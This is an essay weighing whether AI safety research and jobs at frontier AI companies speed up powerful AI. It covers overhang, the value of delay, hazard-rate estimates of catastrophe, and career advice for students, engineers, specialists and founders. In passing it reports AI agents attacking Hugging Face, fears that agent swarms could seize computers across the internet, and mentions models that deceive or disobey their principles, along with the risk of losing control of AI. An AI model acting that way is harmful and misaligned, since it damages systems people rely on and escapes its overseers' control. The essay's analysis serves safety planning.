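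Safety may not require a complete theory of alignment. One reader of Soares's argument suggested that practical alignment methods could be good enough for each generation of AI, and that each generation would then help people prepare for the next. This could greatly shorten the serial work, but only if developers wait whenever those methods fall behind AI capabilities.

Governments also need serial time. Expert 4 notes that shorter timelines give people who care about safety fewer years to reach senior positions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that faster progress will displace workers before they can retrain, though it might also push governments into reforms they would otherwise put off.

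### Overhang and the time that comes back

Christiano argues that faster AI progress now tends to make progress slower later. Besides new algorithms, progress depends on companies investing more, obtaining better chips, training staff and developing products. These can speed up when AI looks more impressive, but they still take time. He finds it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would shorten AI timelines by only half a year.

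In that case, the world would lose a year with today's models and get back half a year with much more capable ones. Let f be the fraction of the acceleration that lasts until the end, and v the value for safety of a year near the end, compared with a year now. The gain equals the loss when:

**v × (1 − f) = 1**

If f is 0.5, speeding up does no net harm as long as a late year is worth at least two early ones. If f is 0.9, a late year has to be worth at least ten.

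In Expert 3's example, too, a late year is worth two early ones, because the problem takes half as long to solve with an AGI to study. Expert 3 and Christiano reach different results because f differs. In Expert 3's example, the period after AGI lasts five years regardless of what happened before, so none of the lost time is recovered.

In 2023, Christiano thought faster AI progress had probably been good for the world until about GPT-3 and had been harmful since, though less harmful than it would seem if one ignored overhang. He does not conclude that people should speed AI up.

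Expert 6 makes a similar argument about spending. If companies spend more on training large models now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly around the time of AGI. That could give researchers and institutions more time with models that are nearly as capable as AGI. Expert 6 adds that the benefit is limited because some alignment research doesn't need the most capable models.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, objected that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. They cited chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason in steps. They said a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and that companies then began training models to use it. Christiano replied that the technique became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it, and that the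 delay had almost no effect on timelines.

Another participant described two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only thing between the world and AGI, so closing it is obviously bad. In the second, several years of research happen overnight and then all progress stops for equally long, so AGI arrives on the same date and people have more time with the better models. The real situation gets closer to the first case when an impressive model attracts money that would otherwise have come later, as ChatGPT did.

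There is little evidence on the size of f. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, described preliminary, unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies. The work found no sign that progress slowed after a large advance. If the same is true of AI today, f is close to 1 and Christiano's argument is weak.

### Competitors, careful leaders and the risks of waiting

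Another possible advantage of an early date, according to Expert 4, is that fewer organisations would be building AGI at the critical time. Expert 11 thinks the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies can deal with one another in good faith and stop reckless newcomers. This expert would approve of someone taking a capabilities job at a large company if they could, without deception, lower the probability that one company assigns to being betrayed by another by 1 per cent. A contribution of 0.1 per cent might be too small to justify the job. If the employee had an insight that would bring AGI forward by six months, Expert 11 thinks revealing it to the company would probably do more harm than good.

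But acceleration often brings in more competitors. Expert 5 opposes anything that makes AI companies look highly profitable, because it encourages others to start their own. ChatGPT had a similar effect on Google, Meta and Chinese investors. The argument about fewer competitors is therefore stronger for a discovery one company keeps secret than for a popular product.

Some people want a careful company to stay in the lead so that it can influence the others. Amodei tries to do this at Anthropic by asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work. He objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which makes others race too, and that a company can set a good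 example from second place. Expert 9 called it extremely irresponsible to accelerate AI on the grounds that the people doing so are friendly.

Waiting can also change which country leads in AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates its own research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later worlds, China is more likely to lead, and there are more years in which a pandemic or a war between great powers could happen first. Later AI may also have a more dangerous design than current models, which learn a good deal about human values from human text. But institutions have longer to prepare, and a small group is less likely to seize control.

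Forethought roughly estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, and 55 to 90 per cent more than in the 2045 one. These figures leave out the risk of a takeover, which Forethought expects to be lower in the later worlds.

These figures can't be used to estimate what a year of delay is worth. One reason the 2035 world looks better is that AI would probably improve more slowly once it began to automate research, because AI arriving late is a sign that progress is hard. Delaying AI in a world where progress is easy would not make progress hard. But the comparison still counts against assuming that later is always better.

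### How the value of a day changes

If a safety paper speeds up AI by a day, the world has one day less with the models of that time. In 2018 that meant one day less to study the models of 2018, whereas today it means one day less with models that can break into companies and help with research.

The safety field can do much more in a day now than it could in 2018. If it has twenty times as many researchers, and better models make each of them twice as productive, then it can do as much research that depends on models in one day as it did in 40 days in 2018. Christiano thought in 2023 that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to the danger.

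This doesn't apply to preparation that depends on how much time passes. If a new theory or an international agreement takes ten years, people who began in 2018 lose a day of preparation for each day of acceleration, whether it happens at the start or near the end. Someone who thinks serial work is the bottleneck therefore has less reason to excuse early acceleration.

A day late in the timeline could also matter more because few days remain. One reader of Soares's argument guessed that each doubling of the period between understanding roughly how to build AGI and having strong superintelligence would be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future. At the higher figure, an extra day is worth about 0.004 per cent if the period lasts a year, and four times as much if it lasts three months. Another reader thought there might be no such period, because people could build superintelligence before they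 understood how it worked.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that extra time is far more useful now than when people first called for a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment.

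Amodei changed his mind about the pace because AI began to speed up its own development markedly from about the summer of 2026, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for interpretability, alignment, testing and more careful operations.

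His view of 2023 was convenient for Anthropic, which was then building large models, and it seems too strong. He had already looked for safety lessons in weaker models the year before, in the induction heads paper he co-wrote. Governments could also have used the time to write laws. His view of the present has better support, because companies have now seen dangerous behaviour in real incidents and can test remedies for it.

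Amodei still rejects a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his follow-up essay of 30 November, in which he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors.

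Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a year or two is much too little. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants companies to pause their research as soon as possible. The project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement.

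Lifland also estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout the takeoff (the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development), the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. He estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

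These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic's six-week delay gains about as much time as Christiano thinks his early work on RLHF lost. If a day now is worth many days in 2018, the delay does much more good than his work did harm by speeding up AI.

### How much risk a month of research removes

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows what one would need to know to put a value on delay. It uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that humanity permanently loses control of AI, given that this hasn't already happened. If the monthly hazards add up to H, then:

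**chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^−H**

In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent over a full-speed takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes such a takeoff to last 18 months, ending when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The average hazard is then 0.077 a month. If companies slow down so that the takeoff lasts 36 months, and the additional safety research cuts the average hazard by two-thirds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 60 per cent. If the research cuts the hazard by only a third over those 36 months, the chance rises to 84 per cent, because people spend twice as long with dangerous systems.

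Delay looks better if the danger comes from each increase in capability rather than each month that passes, because taking the same steps more slowly then adds no danger. A pause on capabilities research also helps more if safety research continues during it. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### What the two sides would have to settle

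| Question | Sooner is worse if | Sooner costs less if |
|---|---|---|
| Can more people or better AI speed up the hardest safety research? | It needs many years of human thought | AI can do it quickly and people can check the result |
| How much of an early acceleration lasts? | Nearly all of it | Half or less |
| Will companies use the final months for safety? | They would use extra time well | They would spend it on capabilities |
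| How much does a month of safety research reduce the risk? | More than a month of waiting adds | Less than a month of waiting adds |
| Who gains from delay? | Careful developers, or countries that can reach an agreement | Developers or governments that take less care |

Some of these questions now have partial answers. In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture debated how AI companies would behave as the danger grew. Christiano expected 5 to 50 per cent of total investment to go to alignment, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. In July 2026, Anthropic used 6 per cent of its research computing power for alignment, which is close to the boundary between the two forecasts, though computing power is only part of investment and other companies may do less. Christiano also thought that, in a typical scenario where things were going badly, worrying evidence would lead to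 one or two years of delay. Alfour doubted that such evidence would be compelling enough. Companies did stop some of their work in response to the incidents of 2026, but so far mostly for weeks.

People who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about how long to delay AI, because their values differ. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long delay would mean more deaths like his. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction would accept more of these deaths than someone who gives most weight to people alive today.

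For an ordinary safety job, however, the two sides may not need to agree. Suppose that an extra year would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or about 0.03 points per day. The average safety researcher's own work shortens timelines by 26 seconds, which raises the chance of catastrophe by about one in 12 million. If 3,000 safety researchers together lower that chance by just one percentage point, each lowers it by one in 300,000, which is 40 times as much as they raise it. One participant in the Conjecture discussion put the harm from side effects at 1 to 10 per cent of the value of safety work, and leaned towards 1 per cent.

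The dispute matters much more for someone who might move the date by days. At the same added risk per day, a method that brought powerful AI forward by four days would raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.11 percentage points. That would cancel more than a tenth of what all 3,000 researchers achieve.

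## What this means at each career stage

Anyone choosing a job in AI safety can compare how far the work would advance safety with how far it would advance capabilities. Suppose that 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities. An average safety researcher adds one part in 1,000 to the safety field's labour. If a tenth of their work spills over, they also add one part in 100,000 to the labour of the capabilities field. In proportion to the size of each field, they advance safety 100 times as far. With M safety researchers, N capabilities researchers and a spillover share of s, the ratio is:

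**N / (M × s)**

| Spillover share | Advance in safety relative to advance in capabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 |

Safety work that spills over completely into capabilities still advances safety ten times as far as capabilities, because the safety field is a tenth of the size. Larger estimates of both fields give a similar ratio. *Why AGI could be here soon*, an undated 80,000 Hours primer, puts the number of people working full time on the risks at a few thousand. With 3,000 of them and 25,000 capabilities researchers, work with a spillover share of 0.1 advances safety 83 times as far as capabilities, compared with 100 times under the smaller estimates.

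The calculation assumes that an extra person speeds up both fields equally. An extra researcher may speed up safety research more, since it depends less on scarce computing power. But someone can spend years on safety research that turns out to be useless, in which case the work's only effect is its spillover into capabilities.

A job's ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress compares percentages of two different things, so a high ratio doesn't settle the choice. Let v be the harm done by one per cent more capabilities progress, divided by the good done by one per cent more safety progress. A safety job does more good than harm if its ratio is greater than v. The MATS staff member thought that one new safety researcher makes up for 100 new capabilities researchers. He took these to be a thousandth of the safety field and a hundredth of the capabilities field, so his estimate implies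 a v of 0.1. His lower figure of 10 capabilities researchers implies a v of 1. The ratio for an average safety job is well above both values.

If someone thinks alignment research is hopeless, they value safety progress at almost nothing, which makes v too large for any job to pass. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he thinks much of the disagreement about working at AI companies comes from this kind of pessimism.

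### Students

Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours consultation told students "don't sweat it". The expert thought very few student projects end up mattering much, so a student should probably choose the one that teaches them most. The earlier formula supports this. Suppose a student spends 180 days on a thesis, is a tenth as productive as an average researcher, and a tenth of the work spills over into capabilities. If a is 0.15, N is 25,000 and others would have done half of it anyway, the thesis brings powerful AI forward by about half a second. A thesis entirely about capabilities would bring it forward by about five seconds.

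A student's career capital matters far more. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd said he plans around three scenarios (Qureshi, 2026). AI companies might automate AI research within a couple of years, they might not do so until the early 2030s, or progress might stall for decades. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. So he thinks younger people should usually plan for a somewhat later date than the earliest plausible one, even though they may then be too late.

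Suppose a student could leave university now and do one unit of good, or build up skills until 2034 and then do ten. The slower plan is better if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that useful work will remain in 2034. Someone who is nearly certain of Irving's timeline of two to three years should reject it. But 80,000 Hours, in its primer, expects unusually valuable opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives, so a student who is still training at that point may still find valuable work afterwards.

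The best objection to telling students not to worry is that a student project can lead to a career. A student who learns to make training large models cheaper becomes attractive to capabilities teams. If one in ten safety trainees goes into capabilities, which is the highest estimate for MATS, and each then brings powerful AI forward by 4.3 minutes, the expected effect is 26 seconds per trainee. That is more than 50 times the effect of the thesis. A student who worries about timelines should therefore think more about which jobs a project prepares them for than about its results.

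Expert 6 also makes an exception to this reassurance, advising against "AGI-bottleneck" work, even for the sake of learning, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards. This is work on whatever is holding AGI back, especially the efficiency of training large models that understand the world. Most academic machine learning isn't of this kind. A student whose method cuts the cost of training a large model should talk to someone experienced before releasing the code.

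### First jobs and doctorates

On the same assumptions, a junior engineer who is half as productive as an average researcher and works on capabilities for two years brings powerful AI forward by about a minute and a half. If the same engineer spends those two years on a safety team with a spillover share of 0.1, they bring it forward by about nine seconds.

Expert 1 in 80,000 Hours' consultation wished that AI companies would slow down, but still thought that someone early in their career should probably take a technical job at one if it suited them better than the alternatives. The expert wrote that, at a junior level, the skills gained probably do more good than the contribution to capabilities does harm, even on many views that consider capabilities work quite harmful. The expert also advised applicants to ask about the company's safety teams, because applicants can often shift a job towards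 safety.

Learning is worth more the longer a person has to use it. Todd calculates that someone who spends a year becoming 20 per cent more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years. A person with only three working years left who spends one of them training must become 50 per cent more productive to get as much done as if they had worked all three. The required gain falls to 25 per cent with five years left and 11 per cent with ten. Short timelines therefore weaken Expert 1's argument, although Todd thinks people should plan for at least five or ten years.

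The argument also depends on the person later using the skills for safety. Expert 4 would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends with AI researchers, came to admire the systems, and ended up believing that people exaggerate the risk. That person might never have heard an argument for this view that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 4 supports taking such a job only if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and continues to read about it. Expert 1 has seen people at these companies come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that wishful thinking and conformity explain much of this change.

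Money can keep people in a job after they have decided to leave. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls this "golden handcuffs", since pay is high and often rewards people for staying through the first few years. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to make departing employees promise not to criticise it. Some people leave anyway. Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his stock options vested, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Nobody knows how many of his colleagues would like to do the same.

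Another objection is that capabilities jobs are a poor place for a beginner to learn. Research posts are so competitive that anyone who gets one can probably already do good research elsewhere, and staff may have little time for mentoring. This is a good reason to doubt that a strong researcher needs a capabilities job as training, but it is less convincing for an engineer who has never worked with large models and wants to learn how companies train them.

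The main drawback of a doctorate is the time it takes. A student who starts now might finish in about 2031, after the dates that Irving and many company researchers expect for the most important changes. The side effects are usually small, because most academic research doesn't address the bottlenecks that worry Expert 6. A doctorate makes most sense for someone who expects these changes later, or whose supervisor already works on safety, so that the research is useful before the degree ends. 80,000 Hours suggests that beginners first apply for entry-level jobs and fellowships and, if that fails, spend one to three years building skills.

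### The 80,000 Hours review

80,000 Hours published its review of jobs at frontier AI companies in June 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024. The review drew on the consultation and two later surveys. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", but its advice about particular jobs is clearer.

80,000 Hours recommends considering safety research, some governance work, information security and the design of policies for releasing models safely. It thinks these can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. Most other jobs, including sales, fundraising, personnel and research on more powerful models, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it.

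The rule of thumb is "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". 80,000 Hours considers this reasonable while nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but not always decisive. The word "primary" allows for alignment research that also makes models more useful. It also makes it easy for people to deceive themselves, since those on a product team can usually find a safety benefit to call primary.

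Some of the review is out of date. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that building larger models contributed most to acceleration and that work after the initial training, such as fine-tuning, contributed less. Since then, companies have made large gains by using that later stage to train models to reason. An engineer on a reinforcement learning team can no longer assume the job is one of the less harmful ones.

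The organisation had also become more cautious between the two versions. In 2023, *Should you work at a leading AI lab* described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety and said that any or all of them might be successfully balancing progress and caution. The 2024 revision describes Altman's dismissal and return, and the departure of senior safety staff from OpenAI, some of whom had reportedly not received the computing power the company had promised them.

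In 2026 Todd still said, in short, that it's complicated. But he put more weight on motives, noting that it is convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well. He wants applicants to have a concrete strategy they couldn't carry out elsewhere. He also suggests they give close friends a written commitment about what they will do if certain things happen, because standards slip gradually.

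### Does it matter if someone else would take the job?

80,000 Hours considers it a weak argument, though a common one, that taking a harmful job is acceptable because the company would otherwise have hired someone else. A job offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that companies are short of good people. 80,000 Hours also thinks that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harm themselves, even if someone else would.

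How much the first point matters depends on what the next-best candidate does if they don't get the job. Suppose they would be 90 per cent as productive as the person hired. If they leave AI, the person hired adds only a tenth of their own output to the industry. If they join another AI company that couldn't otherwise fill a post, the industry gains a whole researcher. A large number of applicants at one company therefore doesn't show that r is high for the industry.

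People probably become harder to replace as they become more senior. Many graduates compete for each junior post, but *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes good AI researchers as worth tens of millions of dollars each and "nearly irreplaceable". The people with the largest effect on capabilities are therefore the least justified in saying that someone else would do their work if they didn't.

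The footnotes to the review discuss a related argument, that a slightly harmful job is acceptable if it helps someone do more good later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because the same reasoning can justify unethical acts, and it generally recommends looking for the experience elsewhere. But it doesn't rule the argument out, since almost any plan to do good carries some risk of harm.

### Refusing, withdrawing and joining with precautions

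Some people think that nobody worried about AI should join a frontier company, even to work on safety. They argue that most of the safety work there helps the company keep building larger models, or gives it an excuse to, without solving the hard problems. A new employee who hopes to raise the alarm may also be disappointed, because senior staff see the most important information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be a single moment when the danger is plain to outsiders.

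Coxon came to a similar view while working at Anthropic. The Financial Express article *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but he has stayed.

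The case against joining an AI company is strong for capabilities jobs but weaker for safety jobs, because tests inside OpenAI in 2026 exposed faults in a model that the company then decided not to release. A particular new employee may or may not do that kind of work.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* makes the opposite case, against "individual withdrawal". Government rules slow everyone down and an agreement between companies slows all of its members, but when one worried person stays away, only that person's contribution is lost. AI companies would then employ fewer people who take the danger seriously. They would probably hire fewer alignment researchers, who would have less access to advanced models, and the people building those models would be less interested in the results.

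The essay also considers how withdrawal affects public opinion. The most prominent signatories of a well-known statement about extinction risk had helped to advance AI. If everyone worried about AI left the field, the remaining experts would tell politicians considering a pause that there was nothing to fear. Start-ups and investment firms would have the same problem.

On the earlier estimates, if 100 average capabilities researchers stayed away, they would delay powerful AI by only about seven hours. But the benefits of joining are uncertain. Most new employees never influence company policy or become famous enough to sway a government, and some stop worrying about the risks. The credibility argument is therefore much stronger for a few eminent scientists than for thousands of junior engineers.

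One reader of the essay replied that people should judge each case separately and keep checking. Someone who joined OpenAI to promote safety should ask after a while what they are working on, whether they have promoted safety at all, and whether colleagues are changing their views in ways they wouldn't endorse. The essayist answered that most people would do more good if they ignored timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. That would be a mistake for anyone whose work might bring advanced AI forward by days, because shortening timelines is part of the risk.

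In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he joined Anthropic despite serious doubts. He is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before leaving to help write the principles that describe how Claude should behave. He thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity's future. He also writes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try.

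Carlsmith considers Anthropic good for the world on balance, because it is more likely than its rivals to do useful things that only a leading company can do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. But he doesn't think his decision depends on this. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing. A person in a suitable job can push in a different direction, so he thinks some people are right to work on safety even at companies that do more harm than good.

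Carlsmith also takes seriously the objection that his job addresses the wrong problem. The greatest danger may come from AI that disobeys its written principles, in which case better principles won't help much. Another worry is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety, and he accepts that he is making this worse.

Before joining Anthropic, he agreed that it would approve anything he published about his own work there, but that he could otherwise write freely if he made clear he spoke only for himself. He plans to keep in touch with people who hold different views and to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. When a reader objected that someone who helps judge a model's safety shouldn't lose a fortune if the model is found unsafe, he agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to accept company shares for now, partly to do good by donating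 and partly for his own and his family's security.

Carlsmith's reasoning is unusually candid, but few beginners could copy it, because he had published his views before he joined, had other good options and could negotiate terms. A new graduate with debts and no reputation has less protection against the same pressures. A more recent comparison is Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company, not just Anthropic, to spend too little on safety.

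### A junior engineer with three offers

Suppose a junior engineer who cares about safety has offers from a frontier company's safety team, the same company's capabilities team and a nonprofit that tests models. The engineer will spend two years in the first job and three in the next. Beginners are assumed to be half as productive as an average researcher, so the first two years count as one. The other inputs are invented to show which ones matter.

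| | Safety team | Capabilities team | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover share in the first job | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Productivity in the next job (average = 1) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Chance that the next job is in safety | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safety work over five years | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Capabilities work over five years | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Net result if v is 1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Net result if v is 10 | 2.5 | −1.2 | 3.0 |

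The last four rows are in years of work by an average researcher. On the safety team, the engineer does one year's worth of safety work at first and then an expected 3 × 1.3 × 0.8 = 3.1, for a total of 4.1. The spillover share of 0.5 is high because the team does some reliability work that the company would otherwise give to a capabilities engineer. Any later safety job has a spillover share of 0.1.

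To combine the two kinds of work, the engineer has to account for the size of each field. With ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, a year of capabilities work is a tenth as large a share of its field as a year of safety work is of its own. That year of capabilities work cancels a tenth of a year of safety work if v is 1, and a whole year if v is 10.

The capabilities team comes last either way. The extra skill the engineer would gain there matters less than the chance of never using it for safety. Even if capabilities work did no harm, the engineer would need an 88 per cent chance of moving to safety afterwards for that offer to match the nonprofit's.

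Choosing between the other two offers is harder. The safety team is better if v is 1, but the nonprofit becomes better at a v between 4 and 5. The nonprofit is also better at a v of 1 if the engineer's chance of staying in safety after the company job is 70 per cent instead of 80. So the engineer should find out what the safety team's last few recruits now do, how much of their time went to products, and whether the nonprofit could easily hire someone just as good.

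Donations could change the order. If the capabilities job paid $200,000 a year more than the nonprofit, the engineer could use the difference to pay another safety researcher for two years. If v is 1, this would raise the capabilities team's result from 1.8 to almost 3.8, slightly above the nonprofit's. But that works only if a good researcher needs funding. The Cognitive Revolution reported in May 2026 that there was plenty of funding for ambitious projects. If so, a person who can do safety work well is worth more to the field than their salary.

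### Mid-career specialists

Over 1,000 days, a specialist who is five times as productive as the average researcher brings powerful AI forward by about 2 minutes on a safety team with a spillover share of 0.1, and by about 22 minutes on a capabilities team. A single publication can have a larger effect than either job. Suppose the specialist invents a tool six months before anyone else would have, and it makes every AI researcher one per cent more productive. With *a* at 0.15, publishing the tool brings powerful AI forward by about six and a half hours. If a company with a fifth of the workforce keeps it private, the effect is about 80 minutes.

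Expert 6 therefore judges a project more by what it does and who learns of it than by whether people call it "capabilities". A researcher should ask whether the work removes a bottleneck, whether it will encourage others to invest more, and whether it makes new alignment research possible. Making an existing model more useful may be fairly safe if it doesn't improve the model's understanding of the world. Expert 6 suggests talking to other people before starting any alignment project that affects a bottleneck, though most of these discussions should end with a decision to go ahead.

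In the consultation by 80,000 Hours, Expert 5 is much stricter about disclosure and wants people to work only where research stays private: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." But safety researchers elsewhere can't use or check private results. A reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* suggests a compromise for ideas that anyone building AGI would have to discover sooner or later. Researchers keep such an idea private until somebody else publishes it, and can then discuss the safety work that depends on it. This is reasonable when the idea would help capabilities now and the safety work can wait.

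Experienced people have less career capital to gain than beginners, so they can focus on being useful soon. 80,000 Hours advises people over 30 to lean towards using their existing skills, people under 24 to lean towards building skills, and those between 25 and 30 to go either way. It suggests that someone with work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field before applying for jobs. A security engineer or a civil servant may need little more preparation than that.

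How useful a specialist's work is also depends on the specialty. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft is useful however responsible the company is, whereas public relations work is useful only if the company deserves to succeed. It has also heard that some companies, while hiring for safety jobs, encourage applicants to try for other posts. A specialist should get the team and its publication policy in writing, and decide again whether to take the job if either later changes.

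### Senior staff, fundraisers and founders

Senior people can have large effects through decisions that other people carry out. Expert 1 objects to jobs in fundraising and hype because they greatly increase capabilities and teach few skills that a safety project needs. A fundraiser who caused the 0.1 per cent rise in staff and computers considered earlier would shorten timelines by about 12 hours, which is as much as more than 160 average capabilities researchers combined.

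Senior staff may also be the only employees who can slow a company down. Expert 4 opposed taking a junior capabilities job to lobby for safety but supported taking a very senior one. Suppose an outstanding capabilities researcher brings powerful AI forward by 86 minutes over 1,000 days, and a two-week pause at their company delays the whole field by 2.8 days. Considering only timelines, staying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of such a pause by more than about 2 percentage points. The fundraiser would have to raise it by more than about 18 points. Both thresholds are minimums, because 2.8 days is a generous estimate of the delay.

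Few people can judge their own influence that precisely, and those who have stayed have an obvious reason to overestimate it. Todd observes that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety has left, and that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years. But he is also frightened by the idea of a leading company with nobody inside who worries about safety. People who stay can usefully test their influence by trying to name a decision that went differently because they were there.

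By 2026, advice to people already working at these companies dealt more with how to use their position than with whether they should have joined. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees whose objections to the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments, and a former head of governance there who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

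Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, calls for more employees to object loudly and, in some cases, to resign and speak publicly. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as villains, which would make recruiting harder. An irreplaceable researcher therefore has more power than a junior colleague, but also more to lose.

Employees could also act together. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that American law protects workers who organise and that a company would hesitate to dismiss dozens of top researchers anyway. Unions at two companies could agree to refuse the same dangerous project, and would face less scrutiny under competition law than the companies would if they made that agreement. This would answer the excuse that a rival will do the work if one company refuses. But enough capabilities researchers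 would have to join, and people who want to slow AI down may already have left capabilities teams.

Founders have the least excuse for ignoring side effects, because they choose what the organisation sells and whom it hires. Someone starting a company to test AI systems can decide not to sell training environments, whereas an employee who opposes selling them can only object or leave. A founder should decide early which investors to accept, since investors who expect rapid growth may later push the company to sell whatever AI developers will pay for. If a safety organisation can survive only by making models more capable, its founder would probably do more good by joining an existing safety organisation.
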